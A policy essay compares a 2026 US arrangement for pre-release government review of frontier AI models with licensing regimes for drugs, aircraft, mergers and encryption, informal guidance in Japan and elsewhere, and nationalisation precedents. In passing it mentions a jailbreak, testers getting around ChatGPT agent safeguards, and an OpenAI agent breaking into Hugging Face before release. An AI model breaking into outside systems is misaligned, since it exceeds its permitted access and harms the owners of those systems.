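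If a design has a feature the standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it and normally publishes them for comment. Manufacturers also know which version of the standards applies, because it is generally the one in force on the day they apply. For a large airliner, the application stays valid for five years.

The FAA has no fixed deadline for deciding whether to certify a new airliner, and the process often takes five years or more. Until it ends, the manufacturer can't deliver planes for passenger service. Flying without an airworthiness certificate is illegal, and the FAA can impose fines or ground the aircraft. A manufacturer can ask a federal appeals court to review a refusal to certify.

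### Large mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 makes companies notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before a large merger. The threshold is public. In 2026, a deal may qualify if the buyer will hold more than $133.9 million of the other company's shares or assets, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds Announced* (2026). Both companies generally file forms and documents, then wait 30 days while one of the agencies considers whether the merger may substantially lessen competition.

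The agency can end the wait early, let it run out or send a "second request" for more information. A second request stops the companies from merging until they have substantially complied and then, usually, waited another 30 days. But the agency can't refuse permission. According to the FTC, the companies may complete the deal when the waiting period ends unless the agency gets a court order to stop it.

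Companies notified US antitrust agencies of 2,006 deals in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Issue Fiscal Year 2025 Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* (2026). *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, 2026) reports that the agencies sent second requests in 41 cases, or about 2%. They took 18 enforcement actions. In eight of those, the companies abandoned or restructured the deal without a lawsuit, so informal pressure works under a formal regime too. But the companies knew that the agency would have to convince a judge if they refused.

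The maximum fine for merging too early is $53,088 a day. Completing a $1 billion deal 30 days early could therefore bring a fine of about $1.6 million, or 0.16% of the price, which many buyers could afford. But a court can also order them to comply. In 1997 two foreign companies, Mahle and Metal Leve, agreed to pay $5.6 million for failing to file and wait, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Failure to Comply with HSR Premerger Notification Requirements* (1998).

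### Encryption exports

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to guess than a 40-bit one.

Until the end of 1996, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies applied for export licences to the State Department, which relied heavily on advice from the NSA. President Clinton then moved the licensing of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. Applicants described their product and its buyers, and officials decided case by case whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy.

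A company could at least predict how officials would treat weak encryption products. They let most software with 40-bit keys through after a quick review, and from 1997 they also allowed 56-bit keys if the company promised to add a way for the authorities to recover them. But the weak products were not much use. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, cracked a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

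The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court. In *Bernstein*, an appeals panel criticised both the lack of a presidential deadline and the lack of court review, but the court later withdrew that ruling.

Exporting encryption without a licence was punishable by up to ten years in prison. Federal prosecutors investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet. They dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

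The law didn't restrict sales to Americans, but it affected them anyway. Netscape made a web browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Many Americans used the weak version because proving their nationality was so much trouble. Anthropic had a similar problem with Fable 5 in June 2026.

In January 2000 the government dropped most of the licence requirements, partly because foreign companies were already selling strong encryption.

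### The six features compared

The column for AI covers the executive order and what officials did in practice.

| Feature | New drugs | Aircraft designs | Large mergers | Encryption exports, 1997–99 | AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined class | Yes | Yes | Yes: deals above a published value | Yes, partly by key length | In part: the threshold is classified |
| Bar until cleared | Yes | Yes | For a limited time | Yes, but only on exports | None in the order; OpenAI waited once |
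| Official decision | Yes: the FDA | Yes: the FAA | Only a court can block a deal | Yes: the Commerce Department, advised by others | OpenAI reported a "green light"; the White House denies giving permission |
| Stated standard | Safe and effective | Detailed airworthiness standards | Effect on competition | Vague: national security and foreign policy | None published |
| Penalty for going ahead | Prosecution and seizure | Fines and grounding | Daily fines and court orders | Fines and prison | None in the order; export controls on one developer, after launch |
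| Way to challenge refusal | Hearing, then an appeals court | Appeals court | The agency has to go to court | Within the Commerce Department only | None in the order |

Encryption export licensing is the closest match in several ways. The product was software, the NSA had great influence and the government's legal power came from export control. The scheme also shows that a licence in the strict legal sense can still give applicants little protection. But an encryption exporter knew that it needed permission, while in July 2026 OpenAI and the White House couldn't agree on whether OpenAI needed it.

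### Three 30-day clocks

The closest parallel to a limited release of an AI model is a drug trial, in which selected people use a product before the company may sell it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR 312*, a company can ship an unapproved drug for a trial if it has an "investigational new drug" application in effect. The procedure has four steps:

1. The sponsor, usually the drug company, sends the FDA its animal tests, manufacturing details and plan for the trial.
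2. The FDA confirms in writing the date on which it received the application. Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* advises sponsors to count from that date.
3. The agency has 30 days to impose a "clinical hold", which stops the trial from starting. It can also let the trial begin early.
4. If the 30 days pass without a hold, the trial may begin, as long as an independent ethics committee has approved it too.

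The FDA often doesn't send a clearance letter at the end of the 30-day waiting period for an investigational new drug (IND) application. WCG's *Can a Protocol Get IRB Approval During the 30-Day IND Waiting Period* describes the usual message as "no news is good news".

The FDA can put a clinical trial on hold only on published grounds, such as an unreasonable risk of injury or too little information to judge the risk. While the agency was writing the rules, one commenter asked that most holds not take effect until the sponsor had exhausted every appeal. The FDA answered in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its procedures had to work for reviewers who have very little time. It generally tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor first, unless patients are in immediate danger.

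Even a mature licensing system lets officials stop something first and argue about it later. The Commerce Department could fairly say its June order to Anthropic did the same. But a drug sponsor gets written reasons for a hold and a deadline for the agency's response to a request to lift it. FDA's 1999 notice, *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date*, confirmed that the agency must respond in writing within 30 calendar days. Anthropic had to find out in meetings what would satisfy officials, who had no deadline to answer.

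#### Who starts the clock?

The 30-day period for a drug trial starts when the FDA receives the application. For an ordinary merger, it starts when both agencies have received both companies' filings, under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. In both cases, the company must wait 30 days unless officials end the period early, and the government has the same 30 days to act.

The AI order's 30 days instead count back from the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, so the developer seems able to shorten the review by handing over the model ten days before that release instead of 30. But the developer may first have to ask whether the order covers its model, a step Latham & Watkins warned developers to expect. The order sets no deadline for the answer, so a developer that waits for one could lose weeks before the 30 days begin.

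#### What does silence mean?

In drug trials and mergers, a company may go ahead if the government says nothing, but officials can still object later. The FDA can put a hold on a trial that is already running, and the merger statute lets the agencies challenge a deal even if they did nothing during the waiting period.

Developers don't need permission under the AI order, so official silence shouldn't matter. But Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 even though officials had reportedly raised no objection before its launch. OpenAI then treated silence as a refusal and waited for clear approval before releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

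#### What stops it?

Suppose a drug sponsor, two merging companies and an AI developer each hand over their material on 2 November and plan to go ahead in early December. On 30 November, officials find something worrying in all three cases.

The FDA can impose a hold that day. The merger agency can send a second request for information, and another 30-day wait starts only after the companies supply it. To extend the wait further, the agency needs the companies' agreement or a court order.

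The FDA and the merger agencies have a moderate way to buy time, but the order gives the officials testing an AI model no equivalent. They can ask the developer for another week, and it can refuse. The government must then either let the launch happen or use a very drastic power from outside the order, such as an export control letter. This makes the request harder to interpret, because the developer can't tell which measure might follow.

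### What the applicant gains

A licensing requirement lets the state keep a dangerous product off the market and gives it test data that it would otherwise have to ask for. Companies get something in return, though this is easy to miss because they usually complain about the cost and the delay.

The main benefit of licensing is a standard that binds the official as well as the applicant. A manufacturer that shows its aircraft meets the airworthiness rules is entitled to a certificate, even if the head of the FAA dislikes its chief executive. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could hold back one company's AI model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but if it did, the rejected developer would have no published standard it could use to show that officials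 had treated it differently.

A known standard also helps companies plan. In August, developers wanted to find out early whether models they were still building would fall under the Framework, Axios reported. A company can look up the threshold for a merger as soon as it starts considering one.

Deadlines matter most to companies with little money to spare, since a long wait may force them to lay off staff or sell to a rival. If a deadline falls on a Sunday, the merger statute extends it to the end of the next working day. The statute also requires each agency to appoint a senior official from outside the case to hear complaints that a second request is too burdensome.

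Companies can also challenge the procedure itself. A new, longer merger form came into force in February 2025, and a year later a federal judge in Texas struck it down. The government had to return to the old form while it appealed, according to Ciani-Dausch and colleagues. A developer would struggle to bring a similar case against the Framework when officials won't let it keep a copy.

The merger system also shows that a government can protect companies' secrets without hiding the rules. Merger filings are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the agencies may generally disclose them only in legal proceedings, but the filing rules, thresholds and annual statistics are public. The AI arrangement protects developers' information but also conceals the procedure, and outsiders don't know how many models officials have reviewed or how often they asked for a delay.

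### Where the comparisons fail

There is no agreed test for whether an AI model is safe enough to release, so developers can't simply copy a drug company's route to approval. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, and an evacuation test can show whether an airliner's passengers get out within 90 seconds. Officials and Anthropic saw the same jailbreak in June and disagreed completely about how serious it was. A benchmark of hacking skill can measure what a model does in a test, but the harm also depends on the model's safeguards, who uses it and how quickly defenders repair their software.

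The test will also keep changing. Cooley notes that officials have to "maintain" the classified benchmark, presumably because AI models keep advancing. Updating it is sensible, but a developer could start training a model under one threshold and finish it under another, without the protection from rule changes that an aircraft manufacturer gets from the date it applies.

AI models also change after release, while an approved pill stays the same unless the company applies to alter it. Retraining a model, adjusting its safeguards or connecting it to new tools could make it more or less dangerous. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, and it would be hard to say whether that was a new product. Developers might put off urgent security fixes if every change needed clearance, but if none did, they could get a cautious version approved and loosen it later.

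Aviation has had the same problem despite decades of practice. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made an automatic flight control system much more powerful. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. This is a good reason to test AI models when they are nearly finished, as officials asked developers to do in August.

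Speed is another difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and gave GPT-6 Astra to its first customers eight weeks later. A ten-month review like the FDA's would have been pointless for a model that OpenAI surpassed so soon. The FDA's 30-day review for drug trials would be more realistic, but the agency can accept a quick review because a first trial usually involves only a few dozen people, whereas a popular AI model can reach millions on its first day.

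A licence that applied only at release may also come too late, because an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. A new drug, by contrast, can't hurt patients until somebody gives it to them. After an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Axios reported that the Framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before release. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

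For reasons like these, a model may be the wrong thing to license. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. Officials could then examine how a company tests and secures everything it builds, much as a bank supervisor examines a bank's lending without approving each loan.

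## When have voluntary schemes elsewhere become compulsory in practice?

Governments often ask companies for things that no law requires. Companies can safely refuse some of these requests but not others, and cases from other industries and countries help explain the difference.

### Administrative guidance in Japan

For decades after the Second World War, Japanese ministries steered much of the economy through "administrative guidance", requests and advice with no legal force. *Privatized Regulation* (Upham, 1996) explains that guidance includes telling companies to do things that a ministry has no power to compel. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg cites estimates that guidance made up 80% of Japanese bureaucratic activity, and writes that compliance was "virtually always obtained".

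Ministries got companies to comply mainly through their control over other decisions. Each ministry handled almost all policy for its own industries, so a company that ignored a request would soon need something from the same officials. In Ginsburg's example, a company that declines to join a voluntary export agreement may find months later that it lacks a crucial permit for a factory at home. Officials rarely had to say this explicitly. Many of them later took jobs in the industries they had regulated, which gave both sides a private way to discuss what a ministry wanted. Courts usually declined to review guidance because it was not a formal act.

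Scholars disagree about how much power this gave the ministries. Some think companies followed guidance only when it served their own interests, and Upham finds that informal pressure worked best where it supported a profitable cartel. The cases of two companies that refused show how much the ministries' power depended on the company's position.

In December 1984 Taiji Sato, who owned a chain of petrol stations called Lions Oil, told the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that he would import cheap petrol from Singapore. The law required him only to notify the ministry. An official objected that imports would undermine the national policy of supporting Japan's refineries, and Sato replied that he had a legal right to go ahead. His tanker reached Kobe on 28 December.

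A week later, three days before Sato had to pay customs duty on the cargo, his bank withdrew his credit. The branch manager told him in tears that the bank couldn't finance a company that did not follow national policy. According to Upham, the Ministry of Finance had apparently issued guidance against lending to such companies. Sato signed a promise not to import petrol, and a member of the refiners' cartel bought the cargo. MITI officials later claimed in private that he had only wanted a payoff.

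One ministry made the request to Sato, and another punished him through a private bank. A company therefore can't judge the risk of refusing by looking only at the powers of the official who is asking. In 1985 parliament then banned petrol imports without a permit, which only companies with refineries in Japan could get. Sato had come close enough to succeeding that MITI no longer trusted guidance to stop the next importer.

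Tokyo Steel refused for much longer and won. From the 1970s MITI pressed small steel mills to cut capacity and merge with larger companies, and many gave in when the market weakened. Tokyo Steel cut its prices instead. It had no debt, so officials couldn't pressure it through a bank, and it had modern equipment and allies in the construction industry and the competition authority. MITI never obtained a law to make it comply.

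### The builder who stopped cooperating

The Supreme Court of Japan set a limit on guidance in July 1985, in a case about a block of flats in Tokyo. The builder had applied in October 1972 for official confirmation that its plans met the building law. Officials had at most 21 days to answer and essentially no discretion to reject plans that complied.

They held back the confirmation while they tried to settle a dispute with the neighbours:

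1. In December they asked the builder to talk to residents who opposed the project. It held more than ten meetings with them.
2. On 15 February 1973 the city announced new height limits, due to take effect on 19 April. It also decided to ask builders with pending applications to redesign their buildings, and to withhold confirmation until they had settled with the neighbours.
3. On 1 March the builder filed a complaint with the city's building review board, demanding a prompt decision. It had realised that if the talks dragged on, the new limits would apply to its building.

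The judges held that the delay became unlawful on 1 March and upheld an award of damages. Until then, the officials could wait a reasonable time to see whether their guidance worked, because the builder was cooperating. Once the builder had seriously and clearly stated that it would no longer accept guidance while its permit was on hold, the officials had to decide on the permit. The court allowed an exception for cases in which a builder's refusal to cooperate would be contrary to justice.

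The ruling protects companies that refuse openly, but most companies under this kind of pressure try hard to avoid doing so. 山本's *行政指導の違法性に関する一考察* makes the same point about guidance in general, which people are legally free to ignore but find very hard to ignore in practice. Under the Japanese rule, OpenAI would probably have had no claim over the 13 days it waited to release GPT-5.6 to the public, because it went along with the process despite objecting publicly. The builder was also in a stronger position than OpenAI because it could point to a deadline and a published standard.

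### A law against penalties for refusing

In 1993 Japan became one of the few countries to regulate informal requests by statute. Article 32 of the law, in Japanese Law Translation's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), forbids officials to treat anyone disadvantageously for not complying with guidance. The current text also contains several rules on how officials may ask:

- They must make clear what they want, why, and who is responsible for the request. If the company asks, they must normally put this in writing.
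- Officials who can't use a permit power, or don't intend to, may not compel a company by hinting that they might.
- Officials who do mention such a power must cite the legal provision, its conditions and the reason those conditions are met.
- Before giving the same guidance to several companies, officials must draw up guidelines and normally publish them.

A similar American law would address many of the complaints about the AI requests. Under it, the White House would normally have had to publish the Framework, and OpenAI could have asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to put his request in writing. If Lutnick had mentioned export controls, he would have had to explain why they applied.

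The Japanese Act has large exceptions, though. It doesn't cover guidance meant to collect information, which might include a request to test a model. It also exempts guidance from local governments, so it wouldn't have helped the builder in Tokyo.

Ginsburg doubts that the Act changed much. If a ministry asks a company to join a cartel and later denies it a factory permit, the company has to show that the two decisions are connected, which the ministry will deny. Officials can also avoid putting a request in writing by saying it was never guidance. Ginsburg found no court cases under the Act in its first two years. Japan's main business federation set up a hotline that received 72 complaints in its first year, but only five of the companies pursued them.

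Some of those who did complain succeeded. When MITI refused to let a gas company expand its sales area, the company pointed out that the refusal had no legal basis, and the publicity forced the ministry to back down. Ginsburg thinks the Act slightly improved companies' bargaining position, because they could now threaten to demand hearings and written reasons. Duck (1995), in *Now That the Fog Has Lifted*, was more hopeful and called the Act a positive first step, but expected some of the improvement to come from the ministries' declining influence.

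### Limits on steel exports

Japanese companies also received requests from the American government. US steel imports rose from about 1.2 million tons in 1957 to 18 million in 1968, and members of Congress introduced bills to impose quotas. The State Department preferred to avoid quotas, which might have provoked retaliation. After six months of talks, Japanese and European steelmakers sent letters saying they intended to limit their exports to the United States. They renewed the promise in 1972, with limits of about 6.5 million tons for Japan and 8 million for Europe, each growing by 2.5% a year.

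Consumers Union, a consumer group, argued that the president had regulated trade without following the procedures Congress had set. It lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Henry A. Kissinger* (1974). Two of the three judges held that the president needed no statute because the limits were unenforceable. They saw little difference between the steel talks and what all presidents do when they urge an industry to act "with the express or implicit warning" of measures to follow. The judges accepted that a request might come with a warning and still called the arrangement voluntary. They were deciding whether the president had taken over a power that belonged to Congress, and were not asked whether the steelmakers were free to refuse.

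Judge Harold Leventhal dissented, partly because the limits worked like quotas in practice. When Japanese steelmakers exported too much in 1969, the excess came off their allowance for 1970, and they agreed to a similar deduction after exceeding the 1972 limit. Leventhal thought the president could probably have imposed limits lawfully, but only after a public procedure in which steel buyers could comment. The State Department had consulted the American steel industry instead.

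The case record contains no mention of a steelmaker refusing, though fear probably wasn't the only reason they went along. Export limits tend to raise prices, so the exporters could earn more on each ton, and the letters were based on the assumption that no producer would lose ground to the others. American buyers, who had no part in the deal, paid the higher prices. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, examined the costs to consumers of what it described as "so-called voluntary" restraints.

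The steelmakers took a legal risk by complying. Competitors who agree to limit supply may break antitrust law, and the trial judge had warned that a request from the president did not exempt them. Congress later gave them immunity in the Trade Act of 1974. A company that goes along with an informal request can't be sure that the request will protect it, as obeying a statute usually would.

### Foreign takeovers and the Oregon wind farms

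The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. For most of its history, companies did not have to tell it about a deal. But since 1988 the president has been able to block or undo a dangerous purchase. If the committee clears a deal, the buyer is normally safe from later action.

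This gave buyers a strong reason to notify the committee, and in 2017 they filed 237 notices. The rate of compliance cannot be calculated, because nobody knows how many other deals buyers should have reported. Lawyers had come to treat notice as more or less compulsory. Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) describes notice as "required" for deals that raise potential security concerns, four years before Congress made it compulsory for any of them.

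The Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012 without first notifying the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The sites were near a naval installation. On 28 September, President Obama ordered Ralls to give up the projects.

Ralls sued and won a partial victory in the D.C. Circuit in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014). The judges held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process because it had not shown the company the unclassified evidence or let it respond. According to Squire Patton Boggs (2014), this was the first time a US appeals court had required the government to share evidence from such a review. The ruling did not give Ralls its wind farms back, and the company settled with the government the following year.

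Debevoise notes that the decision may not help most buyers, because they usually notify the committee before completing a deal, when their rights to the business still depend on the outcome. So the company that skipped voluntary notification got more constitutional protection than the ones that cooperated. The same might be true for AI developers, since a company forced to withdraw a model already on sale, as Anthropic was, can show a judge a clearer loss than one that agrees to delay a release.

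Few buyers would want to rely on profiting from a forced sale, though the Chinese company Kunlun made money on one. It bought the dating app Grindr in stages from 2016 without notifying the committee, which later made it sell. Kunlun got more than twice what it had paid. In 2018 Congress made notice compulsory for some deals, including certain investments in critical technologies.

### Research papers on codes and bird flu

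Around 1980 the NSA wanted to see academic papers on cryptography before publication, because it feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break. The government's first attempts to control this research were clumsy. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. It withdrew the order within months, after protests, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

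A group of academics, joined by the NSA's top lawyer, then considered compulsory review but rejected it, and instead proposed a trial in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. Authors who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the result.

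By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under this procedure and raised concerns about two, both of which it settled with the authors. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a good share of researchers must have taken part. There is no record of the agency punishing anyone for staying out. Davida had opposed the scheme because he feared it would lead to compulsory review, but it did not. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through, which suggests it could not stop publication.

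The government did have powers in reserve. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that officials had applied export rules to academic research, including talks at open meetings inside the United States. But officials had little leverage over most professors, who weren't selling anything. Researchers with federal grants were more exposed to government pressure. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation gave the cryptographer Leonard Adleman a grant on condition that he hold back potentially sensitive results for up to 60 days of review. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same wording for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated a different version.

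The bird-flu papers of 2011 became a test of a similar request in two countries. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not order them to, although the government had helped fund the research.

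The journals were willing to cut the papers if the government found a way to send the full versions to scientists who needed them. This would have been a sort of limited release, but officials never produced a workable system for it. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The journals published both in full, so nobody found out what would have happened if they had refused to make the cuts.

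The Dutch government went further and told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*. He threatened to publish without one, but then applied under protest and received it within days. His employer challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving open whether the law covered scientific papers. Fouchier had complied because the government turned its request into a legal requirement, even though the legal basis for it was uncertain.

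### AI services in China

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, show how a filing can become an approval, although they were compulsory from the start. Companies that offer the public an AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithm with the internet regulator. Chinese law distinguishes a filing from a licence, and ministries generally can't create new licences through their own rules.

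In practice, a company in China has to wait for approval before it opens a service to the public, because the national regulator can suspend services that break the rules. The company submits documents on its training data and safety measures, local officials test the model, and the national regulator decides whether to add the service to its public list. Baidu gave its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, once it had approval. By the end of March 2025, the list contained 346 services.

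Chinese developers at least know a good deal about the test. Under guidance published in 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, a model was supposed to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Much of the standard concerns political content, and a similar test in a democracy would be an outrage, but developers can prepare for the Chinese test more easily than for the American Framework.

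### Testing agreements in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model or stop a launch. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, though several were slow to give the institute access before release. The institute has since tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

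Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and shared it with the institute only afterwards. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its promises, but the government did not penalise it, and Google signed a closer research agreement with the institute that December.

Companies cooperate partly because the testing is useful to them. In 2025 the institute's experts found ways around the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed them before launch. The Labour government's 2024 promise of binding requirements for the most powerful models may also have encouraged developers to cooperate. But the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, so the threat was distant.

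### Which conditions does the American arrangement meet?

The table leaves out China, where the filing was compulsory from the start, and the Dutch licence, which was an order.

| Scheme | Power behind the request | After a refusal | Did the recipient need the government again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese guidance | Permits, and influence over banks | Lions Oil lost its credit; Tokyo Steel prospered | Constantly |
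| Steel exports to the US | Import quotas | No known refusal | Yes, to keep selling there |
| Foreign takeovers before 2018 | Forced sale | Ralls had to sell | Sometimes |
| Cryptography papers | Secrecy orders and export rules | No known penalty | Mainly researchers with grants |
| Bird-flu papers in the US | Research funding | The journals never refused | The scientists did, the journals less so |
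| British AI testing | None that could stop a launch | No penalty for Google | Not much |
| US requests to AI developers, 2026 | Export controls | Anthropic had to withdraw two models | With every major model |

Requests became nearly compulsory in Japan and in foreign takeovers, where officials could seriously harm a company that refused and others could see that they had done so. In Japan, companies also regularly needed decisions from the same ministries. The British testing agreements and the review of cryptography papers stayed voluntary. The American bird-flu request was probably voluntary too, though nobody tested this by refusing. Steel is a mixed case because the exporters had good reasons of their own to accept limits.

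Schemes that stayed voluntary and schemes that became compulsory in practice both rewarded those who complied. Steelmakers, foreign buyers and AI developers whose models were tested by Britain all got something in return. A government power that exists on paper isn't enough to make a scheme compulsory either. The Patent Office used such a power against Davida but retreated after protests, so researchers could reasonably conclude that refusing was safe.

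The American arrangement of 2026 meets most of the conditions that make a request hard to refuse. The Commerce Department can impose an export control in an afternoon, and every developer saw it do so to Anthropic. Developers release major models every few months, so they will soon have to deal with the same officials again. Courts are unlikely to help in time, and the United States has no law like Japan's ban on penalising companies for ignoring guidance.

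The way the US government is organised adds to the pressure on developers. CAISI and the bureau that controls exports both answer to Lutnick, whereas Britain's testers belong to a different department from the officials who license exports. A developer that turns down CAISI's testers is therefore refusing a department that can also restrict its sales. This hardly mattered before the June shutdown, when CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic looked much like the British ones.

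Two conditions are only partly met. Like Tokyo Steel, the largest developers are rich and have powerful friends. But they depend heavily on outside investors, and their need to keep raising money makes them more like Lions Oil. It is also unclear whether officials would punish a milder refusal than Anthropic's.

If one developer refused a request without penalty, the others would not necessarily be freer. Sato's tanker led to a permit law within a year, and Congress required some foreign investors to notify CFIUS after decades of voluntary notification. If developers stopped complying with the requests, the government might ask Congress for the licensing power it now says it doesn't want.

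## How far is this from nationalisation?

Even if Congress created a licensing power, developers would still own their companies. But in 2026 politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders talked about public stakes in AI developers, and some commentators wanted the state to take them over completely. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can "obscure as much as it clarifies". One reason is that it suggests a single moment when a company changes hands. Checking an owner's rights one by one is more useful.

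### Seven rights of an owner

Someone who owns a bakery outright can keep the profits, hire and fire the manager, set the price of bread, turn customers away, choose the opening day, work on new recipes and sell the business. These rights can be separated. A baker who joins a franchise, for example, still keeps the profits but may have to use the franchise's recipes.

The table applies the same list to frontier AI developers.

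| Right | What the US government did in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Take profits | Nothing known, though Anthropic promised it a significant amount of computing power | No end date announced |
| Appoint managers | Nothing known | – |
| Set prices | Nothing known | – |
| Choose customers | Barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, then listed the permitted users of one; approved OpenAI's first GPT-5.6 customers, by its chief executive's account | 18 days for Anthropic, 13 for OpenAI |
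| Time releases | Forced Anthropic's two models offline; asked OpenAI to limit a launch | Up to 19 days for Anthropic, at most 13 for OpenAI |
| Direct research | Got Anthropic to set up teams on shared priorities; discussed unspecified changes with OpenAI | No end date announced for Anthropic |
| Sell the firm | Nothing known; Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public | – |

The government therefore clearly exercised two of the seven rights, over two companies, for less than three weeks each, and used them to restrict what the companies did. Officials could keep a customer from using Mythos 5 but could not make Anthropic serve one.

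The promises of research and computing power could matter more in the long run because they have no announced end date. If Anthropic supplies free computing power partly because it fears another export control, the government is getting something like a dividend in computing power instead of cash. But nobody outside the talks knows how much Anthropic promised, and it might have offered some of this help anyway.

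Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over its limits on military use is the best evidence that the state does not own the company in any practical sense. An owner who disliked the limits would have told the managers to drop them and replaced any who refused. The government could threaten Anthropic, for instance with the Defense Production Act, and punish it as a supplier, but it couldn't give the company orders as an owner could.

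### When the state owned the atom

For a real state monopoly, we can look at atomic energy. A year after Hiroshima, the U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, gave a new five-member Atomic Energy Commission most of an owner's rights over the technology:

- The Commission became the only lawful owner of plants that produced fissionable material, apart from research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time.
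- It took title to all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and had to pay "just compensation" to anyone who lost property.
- The president decided at least once a year how much material to produce.
- The Commission chose who could use the material for research, medicine or industry, and had to recall it from anyone who ignored the safety standards.

Private companies still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, as a contractor. Under the Act, contractors had to accept frequent inspections and couldn't subcontract without permission. Private uranium mining also continued, but miners needed a licence to sell more than small quantities of ore. So a technology can be thoroughly nationalised while private firms employ the staff and earn a fee.

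Under an equivalent law for AI, the state would own every frontier model's weights and every data centre able to train such a model. The president would decide each year how many models to train, and OpenAI's engineers might train them under contract. Nothing the government did in 2026 comes close to this.

Eight years later, the U.S. Congress separated some of these rights in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. It created commercial licences that let an electricity company own a reactor, run it and sell the power. It also provided for hearings and judicial review, which AI developers lack when officials ask them to wait. But Congress still considered it "essential to the common defense and security" that the United States own the nuclear material, so a company could own a reactor but not its fuel. According to notes to the U.S. Code on CustomsMobile, the government also owned any such material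 that a licensed reactor produced, until Congress changed the law in 1964.

The government still bore risks after giving up ownership. A serious nuclear accident could have bankrupted an electricity company, so in 1957 Congress allowed the government to pay part of the public's damages and to limit the companies' liability. This policy is still in the US Code on GovInfo. If a licensed AI model caused a disaster that its developer couldn't pay for, Congress might come under similar pressure.

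Atomic energy began as a secret government project, so there was little private property to take when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. AI developers, by contrast, are private companies, and investors have valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, so copying the 1946 Act for AI would be very expensive.

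### Intel, U.S. Steel and Nvidia

In 2025 the Trump administration acquired smaller interests in three companies, and each arrangement gave it a different right.

In August 2025 the government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to the company. It gained a claim on Intel's future profits, but it got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters, so Intel's managers kept control.

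The U.S. Steel arrangement, by contrast, gives the government a veto over certain decisions but no right to profits. In June 2025 Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company in return for a "golden share", which lets the president block moves such as taking the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad or closing plants early. That September the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told its chief executive that the government would not allow it.

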